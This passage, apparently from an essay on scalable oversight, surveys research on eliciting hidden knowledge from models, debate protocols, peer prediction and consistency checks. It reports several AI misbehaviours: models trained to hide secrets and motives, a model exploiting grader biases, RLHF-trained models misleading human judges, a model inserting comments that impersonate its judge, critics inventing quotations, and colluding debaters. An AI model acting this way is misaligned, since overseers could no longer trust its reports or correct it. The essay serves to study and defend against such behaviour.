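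### Models that hide what they know

To study concealment, researchers can train a model to keep a secret and then try to extract it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of model trained this way: one hides a keyword, one an encoded instruction that it is following, and one its knowledge of the user's gender. All three conceal the secret when asked directly. Many of the elicitation techniques in the study substantially improved an auditor's chances of finding it.

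A model may store a planted secret differently from something it learned normally. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen models, whose Chinese developers trained them to censor some subjects. The simplest way to detect a false answer was to show it to the same model and ask whether it was true, and this was hard to improve on. Probes trained on ordinary factual statements did nearly as well on one model and worse on another.

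The transfer of those probes suggests that the models still represent the truth even when they have learned to say something false. The success of simply asking is less reassuring, because these models had learned to give censored answers but apparently not to defend them in a separate check. An AI with a reason to mislead an overseer about a flaw would have the same reason to say its warning was true when asked afterwards.

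Honesty training had small, mixed effects. Fine-tuning on examples that encourage a model to confess and disclose hidden information made one of the two Qwen models better at recognising its own false answers, but not the other.

### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what researchers build it to detect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to describe activations in ordinary language. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. By the end of training, the rebuilt activations account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

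This training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the Alignment Research Center's objection to similar prize entries, that false answers can also carry useful information, applies here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. This makes a code in the wording unlikely, but it doesn't rule out false claims, which would also survive paraphrasing.

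The texts contain many false claims, for instance that a passage about Korean history names a particular source when it doesn't. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a false claim related to the passage damaged the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that some false claims carry information, as the objection predicts. Broad themes and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more often true, so the researchers trust those more.

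One experiment showed that a description can capture something that drives behaviour. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often.

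The method also helped auditors find a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with no access to the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

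#### Reading a credence

The experiment that came closest to measuring r examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. The descriptions showed signs of this belief on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations in the sample. The researchers could not check the belief itself, so they altered the prompts and the model's internal state. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs, and artificially strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested increased them.

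Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure moves in the right direction but warn that it isn't calibrated, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model has a credence of 0.20. The accuracy test needs an actual number because its result can depend on whether r is 0.50 or 0.60, and these descriptions aren't precise enough to distinguish the two.

An overseer would also want to ask about a specific flaw instead of waiting for it to appear in a description. Researchers have trained "activation oracles", real versions of the reporter in the vault example, to answer questions about an activation. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%, and the oracles gave confident, made-up explanations. A question's wording can also suggest an answer, so a plausible reply about a flaw might be a guess.

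Models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. He gives it as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from a better way to read out the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning.

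### Where the known answers come in

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers judged success against something they already knew. They had the maths answers and the bloggers' self-reported genders, and they had planted the secrets and the hidden motive. Even the test for beliefs about being tested relied on the researchers knowing which conversations were tests.

Known answers also helped set up some of the methods. Canavan and colleagues chose which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true" by checking which scored better, and took activations from the layer where contrast-consistent search had worked best on ordinary maths problems. Wen and colleagues also reported results for contrast-consistent search at its best layer. In the audit for a hidden motive, the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had found traces of that motive. Descriptions from a later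 layer mentioned individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

When only the AI can see a flaw, an overseer would have to make these choices using flaws that people have already found. Canavan and colleagues warn that if the method then failed on the new case, the failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm. Checking the results for obvious mistakes might not help, because a method that tracked human opinion would give answers that people found convincing, while one that had found the truth would sometimes contradict them.

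## Debate and other help for a human judge

An overseer who can't extract the answer from an AI can try to become a better judge of what the AI says. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. With these methods, a judge gets structured help, usually from other AI models, then gives a verdict that the overseer uses as the reference answer.

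### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the best-known form of help, debate, in 2018. It has four steps:

- two equally capable AI models take opposite sides on a question, or one gives an answer and the other attacks it;
- they argue for a fixed number of rounds, replying to each other;
- a weaker judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the arguments and picks a winner;
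- the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and developers use these rewards to train both models.

Because the rewards are zero-sum, neither model gains by letting the other's false claim stand.

The judge can settle a debate without understanding the whole dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single step, which calls a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can then decide the debate by looking up the version number, without reading the program.

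Irving and his co-authors proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing time can settle problems that would take far too long to solve or check directly. Real debaters don't play perfectly, so in practice the method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the best way to win is usually to defend the right answer, and training should make models more honest. But if a judge finds a confident falsehood more convincing than a careful correction, training will favour the falsehood.

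### Flaws that nobody can find

A false argument can win even when both debaters know it is false. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. The honest debater has to challenge one range and can only guess which. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten, and they repeat this until a single number is left for the judge to check. That number is almost never a factor, so the dishonest debater almost always wins.

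Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments. It could easily arise with the software update too. A debater could claim the update is safe because each of its thousand parts is safe, and an opponent could have good reason to think one part is flawed without being able to say which.

### Prover-estimator debate

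Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

- a prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims;
- an estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true;
- the prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right;
- they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

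If the prover gets the direction of the estimator's error right, it earns a reward proportional to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, human judgement determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is determined by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the probabilities it gives to the parts of that claim.

Suppose exactly one of the ten subclaims in a false argument is false, and neither model can identify it. In ordinary debate, the opponent would find it only one time in ten. Here the estimator can instead give every subclaim a probability of 0.9. If the prover challenges this as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. Challenging it as too high also averages zero, so hiding the flaw gains the prover nothing on average. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its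 answer matches one drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. An estimator that accounts for one subclaim being false will give the whole argument a low probability, so a false answer tends to miss that reward too.

The main theorem has two parts. The first says that whatever strategy a dishonest prover uses, some estimator can hold its average reward down without using vastly more computation than the prover. The second says that an honest prover can always earn at least a certain amount, under two conditions:

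- provability: the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up;
- stability: if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a number fixed in advance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with the question of whether most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, many would have to be wrong before the majority changed, and ρ is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, because an error in any one step makes the argument fail.

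The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, this reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so training has to detect a very small advantage for honesty when an argument is fragile. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so the theorem is useful only if each step has few subclaims.

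The prover can lose with a true argument if the argument isn't stable enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error because the method can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. The overseer could therefore reject a correct warning about an attack that works only if ten separate steps all succeed.

The theorem also assumes that humans judge the simple claims at the end correctly. It defines the right answer as the one supported by an argument that people could in principle check in full, even if checking it would take far too long. It doesn't cover flaws that no such argument could establish.

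The original 2025 version defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

A correct theorem about equilibria doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to do prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the smallest prover barely changed. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original question. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory. Results from models that can't break a question into relevant parts are weak evidence about how more capable models would do.

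### Experiments that hide the answer from the judge

Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. They can apply the accuracy test exactly, by comparing the judge's answers before and after the debate with the truth. They also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and a judge may question the model. In many experiments they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

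Early experiments often gave the debaters a passage that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-workers found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges in that study also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. But the benefit shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, which suggests that the debaters helped partly by supplying evidence from it. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton found smaller benefits on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge.

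#### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments on scientific and technological subjects that few non-experts know much about. About half began with a false general belief about their subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. In the debate condition, each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

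Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, but did not meaningfully change with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate therefore passes the accuracy test on average. But the debate group started below 50%, so part of its gain could have come from people who guessed badly the first time and then guessed again. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above chance.

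Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Confident judgements were also more often correct. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all judgements after debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

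#### AI judges

Results with AI judges were mixed. Reading the same debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. In another experiment, Carro and colleagues instructed copies of one model to hold true or false general beliefs, then had them discuss their verdicts in groups of three. Judges who were alone in having the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while judges who were alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. If lies were harder to defend, we'd expect the opposite, which is what happened when the groups contained different models.

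Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique helped as much as a full exchange.

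Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before using debate. The conditions are still a hypothesis, since the evidence covers only five pairs. Testing whether the critic is better than the judge also requires questions with known answers.

Models may help a weak judge more by collaborating than by debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together. For one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges.

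### Help for human fact-checkers

An assistant can also help a judge by supplying evidence, reasoning or a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared these kinds of help. Participants judged whether sentences from an AI model's replies were accurate, and the researchers scored their judgments against labels from high-quality human raters. On 1,918 sentences, an AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time.

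The AI had low confidence in its verdict on 280 of the sentences. It was right on 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested how nine kinds of AI help affected people's accuracy on these difficult sentences. The only kind that significantly improved it was showing people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help.

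Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well made people more accurate when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but significantly less accurate when it was wrong. They relied on the AI too much, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two analyses that argued for opposite verdicts, a kind of one-round debate, neither helped nor hurt.

The combined system reached 91.3% when it used the majority vote of groups of people who had seen the search results and quotations. In a later round, more practised participants scored 82.7% over the full set without help. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer made a significant difference to these participants' accuracy, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

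An overseer could reasonably ask an AI for evidence before asking for its opinion. But in this study, help worked on sentences where people were already better than the AI, and the AI decided the other 85% alone. People might not be better than a superhuman AI on any question. The AI also chose the quotations. It was trying to be accurate, but a dishonest assistant could mislead people with genuine quotations.

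### Training a model to win approval

The fact-checking assistant wasn't learning how to persuade its users, but developers create pressure to learn this when they use a judge's verdicts as rewards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models this way and gave people three to ten minutes to judge their answers to reading questions and programming problems. The models became more convincing without becoming more correct. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

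For comparison, the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead. Correctness rose, and the rate of mistaken approval increased much less. This suggested that the imperfect reward had taught the models to mislead people.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review in ICLR Blogposts, reports major bugs in the original study that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, the reviewers found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but the original study is weak evidence of how much models mislead people in practice.

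The evidence from AI judges is clearer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school maths problems using a judge that had no access to the correct answers. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the models' accuracy stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 74% of all answers were wrong but approved by the judge.

#### Adding an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could prevent this. They trained a model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker model as the judge, and used the true answers only to measure the results. Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training.

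In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge remained much more reliable, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. Preventing the later decline matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

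But the critic won by exploiting the judge rather than by being honest. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues got good results only after limiting critiques to 150 words. With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem. The researchers think exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

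They also used true answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. This critic improved slowly, even though a critic trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. So a model can recognise a wrong solution and still struggle to convince a judge, which is a problem for the assumption that truth is easier to defend.

A dishonest critic may not matter for training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a companion post with the same title, explain that developers would discard the debate after training and use only the model that gives the first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and say its lies are acceptable as long as the first answer becomes more accurate. They expect humans to write the rules and audit the results, but AIs to do most of the judging, because people can't read millions of words quickly enough.

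This makes debate more promising for training an AI than for producing reference answers. A critic that always attacks can push a model towards better solutions even if the judge wrongly rejects many of them, but an overseer checking whether a particular update has a flaw needs the judge's verdict to be right.

### When the experimenters don't know either

The debaters in these experiments didn't need the answer key to argue, and the judges decided without seeing it. If debate works when only the researchers know the answer, it is natural to expect it to work when nobody does, since the judge is in the same position either way.

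The questions in debate experiments, however, probably differ from those that only a superhuman AI can answer. Researchers know the answer to a test question because someone has already established it, often by running a program, reading a passage or checking a calculation. Debaters can lead a judge to the same kind of check, but there may be no such check for a flaw that only the AI can recognise. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), one of the early studies with hidden passages, warns that on some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge, leading to a stalemate.

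The gap in ability may also be much larger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that debate outcomes on a set of questions about common misconceptions depended on the judge's general ability and not on the debaters'. This helps if the judge is an AI that can improve, but a human judge's ability stays roughly the same. Elasky and colleagues report that success rates fell across the four kinds of oversight in the study as the supervised AI became stronger.

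Debate also helps less against sincere mistakes than against lies. In most of these experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model. If that model has a credence of 0.90 in a flaw that doesn't exist, the copy arguing that the update is safe may not know the argument that would show the flaw isn't there. It has a strong incentive to look for one, but it starts with the same gaps in knowledge as its opponent.

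For Kenton and colleagues, the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate extend to tasks without verifiable answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest studying such tasks by treating a more powerful AI judge's answers as correct. Researchers could then measure the benefits of debate, but only against that judge's answers, which could share the debaters' mistakes.

Even if the results for human judges carried over unchanged, the verdicts would make a weak reference. With a judge who is right 57.6% of the time, the earlier formula for independent errors implies that a true gain of 10 percentage points would show up as about 1.5 points. With the weighted vote, which was right 65.3% of the time, it would show up as about 3 points. Both figures assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to the AI, although AI models supplied all the arguments the judge heard.

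### Judging the judge's change of mind

A judge's belief after a debate is also a product of AI influence. Suppose a warning from the AI raised the overseer's credence in the flaw from 0.30 to 0.80, and a debate then raised it to 0.85. If the overseer uses 0.85 as the reference, the warning passes with a gain of 0.30. It would have failed if the debate had instead lowered their credence to 0.20. The overseer should also check whether the debate made their belief more accurate, but they can't use 0.85 as the reference for that, because any change passes when judged by the credence it produced.

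A second debate about whether the first was misleading would raise the same question. A separate judge who never heard the original warning would help, because the warning couldn't have biased that judge directly. But the judge would still have formed an opinion by listening to AI models, and the overseer would need some reason to think those models had led the judge towards the truth.

Debate has an advantage over hearing from one AI, because neither debater controls everything the judge hears, and each is rewarded for exposing the other's attempts to mislead. That protection disappears if the debaters cooperate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, and they propose starting debate training before models become misaligned.

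An overseer can stop the regress by treating a debate like a warning with known error rates. If debates of a certain kind have led judges to the right answer 80% of the time, the overseer can give a new verdict that much weight without holding another debate. But those rates come from questions whose answers someone has checked. A later section covers the problem of extending them to questions nobody can check.

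The regress also stops when a debate reaches something the judge can verify without relying on a model, such as the version number of a library. The judge can then learn from untrustworthy debaters, because the judge doesn't have to take their word for the decisive fact. If the dispute about the update depends on a step that only an AI can evaluate, the judge still has to decide which AI to believe.

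## Scoring answers by agreement and consistency

An overseer who can't decide which AI to believe can still compare the answers of several AIs. The simplest way is to count votes, but that rewards an AI for saying whatever the others are likely to say. Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps predict other respondents' answers.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction for reviews of products and sellers, where nobody can check whether reviewers report what they experienced. The system updates its prediction of another reviewer's report based on the first reviewer's, then uses a proper scoring rule to pay the first reviewer according to how accurate that prediction was. If everyone else is honest, a reviewer earns the most by being honest too. Whoever runs the system has to know in advance how reviewers' experiences are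 related.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, removes that requirement. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They score higher for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If people expect 10% of respondents to report a flaw and 20% do, those who reported it get a bonus. This encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to treat it as evidence that others hold it too, so they expect the crowd to underestimate how common it is.

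### Peer prediction with AI models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Each round has three roles:

- the source gives the answer being scored;
- the target answers the same question;
- the expert, which can be a much smaller model, predicts the target's answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it.

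The source's score is

log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the target's answer is that the update has a flaw, and the expert gave that answer a probability of 0.25 before seeing the source's analysis. If the analysis raises the probability to 0.60, the source scores log(0.60/0.25), or about 0.88. If it lowers the probability to 0.20, the source scores about -0.22. Each model serves in turn as source and target, and its final score is its average score as a source. The expert receives a separate score for accurate probabilities.

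Because of the second term, stating the obvious scores very little. If the expert already gives "no flaw" a probability of 0.95 and the source raises it to 0.97, the source scores only 0.02. The source also doesn't have to agree with the target. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so the source's correct answer can help the expert predict the target's mistake.

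#### What the honesty theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes a shared prior, so all the models and experts start with the same probabilities for every combination of honest answers. Under that assumption, everyone answering honestly is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. This follows because an honest source's average score measures how much information its answer carries about the target's answer, and altering an answer can't add information.

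The theorem allows ties. Suppose half of all updates are flawed, and two models are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of updates, and honest answers earn an average of 0.22. If one model reverses its answers, its average falls to −0.75. But if both reverse every answer, they still agree on 82% of updates and earn 0.22, so the scores can't distinguish them from two honest models.

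The proof also assumes a model can only alter its own honest answer. Real models can base their reports on something else, such as what a human would conclude from the update's documentation. If both models can predict the human's verdict perfectly, and the expert can't predict it at all without help, each model receives an average reward of 0.69, about three times the reward for honesty. Models trained on such scores could therefore learn to be human simulators.

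A shared prior is unrealistic, since models learn from different data. The second theorem lets priors differ, as long as they come from the same population and don't differ too much. With enough participants and experts, honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, so someone who lies while everyone else is honest can expect to gain only a small amount, ε.

The theorem can require many participants and experts. Suppose there are two possible answers and nobody gives either a probability below 1%. To keep ε at 0.1 with 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires about 7,200 participants and as many experts. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

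#### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas, using models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters. They hid the correct answers from the method and used them only to measure accuracy.

The main training experiment started with a model of 8 billion parameters whose accuracy had been reduced by training on 50,000 deceptive answers. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary model judge with 7 billion parameters recovered less.

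In another experiment, the researchers prompted copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively, and checked how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction worked better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge.

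Qiu and colleagues explain that a weaker expert does better because it has to rely on the source's answer, which makes an honest source more valuable and a deceptive one more damaging. A strong expert can work out the target's answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference.

Most of the deceptive models were following a prompt that told them to give false but convincing answers. An AI with its own reasons to mislead might do so in different ways. To address this, the researchers also tested the model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained on human approval, and found the same trend. This is only modest reassurance, because critics have since found bugs in how that model was trained.

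Detecting deception also isn't the same as finding the right answer. Qiu and colleagues measured how the scores correlated with correctness on individual answers:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The researchers point out that correlations between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The scores tracked accuracy much better when averaged over whole subjects, with a correlation of 0.80 in mathematics, though it was only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

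The scores are also relative, so they can rank two models, but a score of 0.88 isn't a credence and can't be used as r in the accuracy test. Even the ranking is unreliable on a single question. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered a question, the honest copy scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models.

Collusion is a further problem, because the theorems cover only a participant who lies alone. In tests with four participants and an expert of 7 billion parameters, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

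### Knowledge that nobody else has

Forecasters face a similar problem with questions that may never have a checkable answer, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and rewarding each forecaster for predicting the other group's median forecast.

In one example of this risk, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. If Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the careful work, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, 500 million is the only equilibrium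 left.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about a month ahead. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate.

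On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the group judged on outcomes, −0.52 for the group judged against the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group judged against the panel did slightly but significantly worse than the group judged on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61).

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts about threats to humanity. The experiment supports this to some extent, since trying to match a skilled panel made people more accurate. But the panel's members had earned their reputation on questions with known outcomes, and they could find much the same information as everyone else.

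When only one forecaster has some crucial information, the scoring rewards them for ignoring it. Someone who has read an important article in a rarely spoken language can expect a better score by leaving it out of their forecast if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

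If only the AI can find the flaw, no team is large enough to find it without the AI. Peer prediction has the same limitation. If the other models' answers are unrelated to whether the flaw exists, a true warning doesn't help predict them and earns no reward on average. The AI would score higher by reporting something the others also know. Peer prediction can therefore reward an AI for honesty about what its peers can at least partly detect, but a superhuman AI surrounded by weaker models may know much more than that.

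### Consistency checks

An overseer can also compare an AI's answers with each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for contradictions in tasks where people can't easily judge whether an answer is correct. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that assigned bail to a defendant only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. An overseer can tell that at least one answer in each pair must be wrong without knowing which one.

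Credences work the same way. If an overseer has a credence of 0.80 that the update has a flaw and 0.60 that it has none, the two add up to 1.40 when they should add up to 1. Subtracting 0.20 from each gives 0.60 and 0.40, and this improves the total Brier score whatever the truth is:

| | Total error at 0.80 and 0.60 | Total error at 0.60 and 0.40 | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists | 0.40 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
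| There is no flaw | 0.80 | 0.72 | +0.08 |

If an AI points out the contradiction and the overseer corrects it this way, the overseer's beliefs become more accurate overall. This is a rare case in which influence passes the accuracy test without a reference answer. One of the two credences may still get worse. If the flaw exists, the fall from 0.80 to 0.60 moves that credence away from the truth, but the improvement in the other credence outweighs the loss.

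*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a forecaster's contradictory probabilities. It also describes a procedure for making a forecaster's probabilities more consistent. Such a procedure can remove contradictions without adding any information about the world, so passing the check proves little about accuracy. An AI passes perfectly if it gives a probability of 0.99 that a flaw exists and 0.01 that it doesn't, even when there is no flaw. An AI that lies consistently also passes. Internal coherence maximization, the earlier method for labelling claims, has the same weakness.

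### Estimating error rates from agreement

How often models agree can sometimes show how accurate they are, even when nobody knows any of the true answers. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions they agree on is a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 82%, a is either 0.90 or 0.10.

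Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests that may differ in accuracy, without knowing who has the disease. Doctors give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of disease. The six unknowns are the share of people with the disease in each population and each test's false positive and false negative rates. Each population provides three independent numbers, because two tests have four possible combinations of results and the proportions of people with each combination add up to 1. This gives six equations in six unknowns, which can usually be solved.

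They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium. Without using any confirmed diagnoses, they estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture, and found nearly the same rates, 3.0% and 3.3%.

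An overseer could try the same method with two AI models and two batches of updates, one from a careful supplier and one from a careless one. Each model's error rates would have to be the same for both batches. The overseer would also have to rule out a second solution, in which the sick and healthy groups swap places and accurate tests become inaccurate ones, like the 0.10 in the example above. Hui and Walter do this by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. That assumption is safe for an established medical test but harder to justify for an AI that may be misreporting what it knows.

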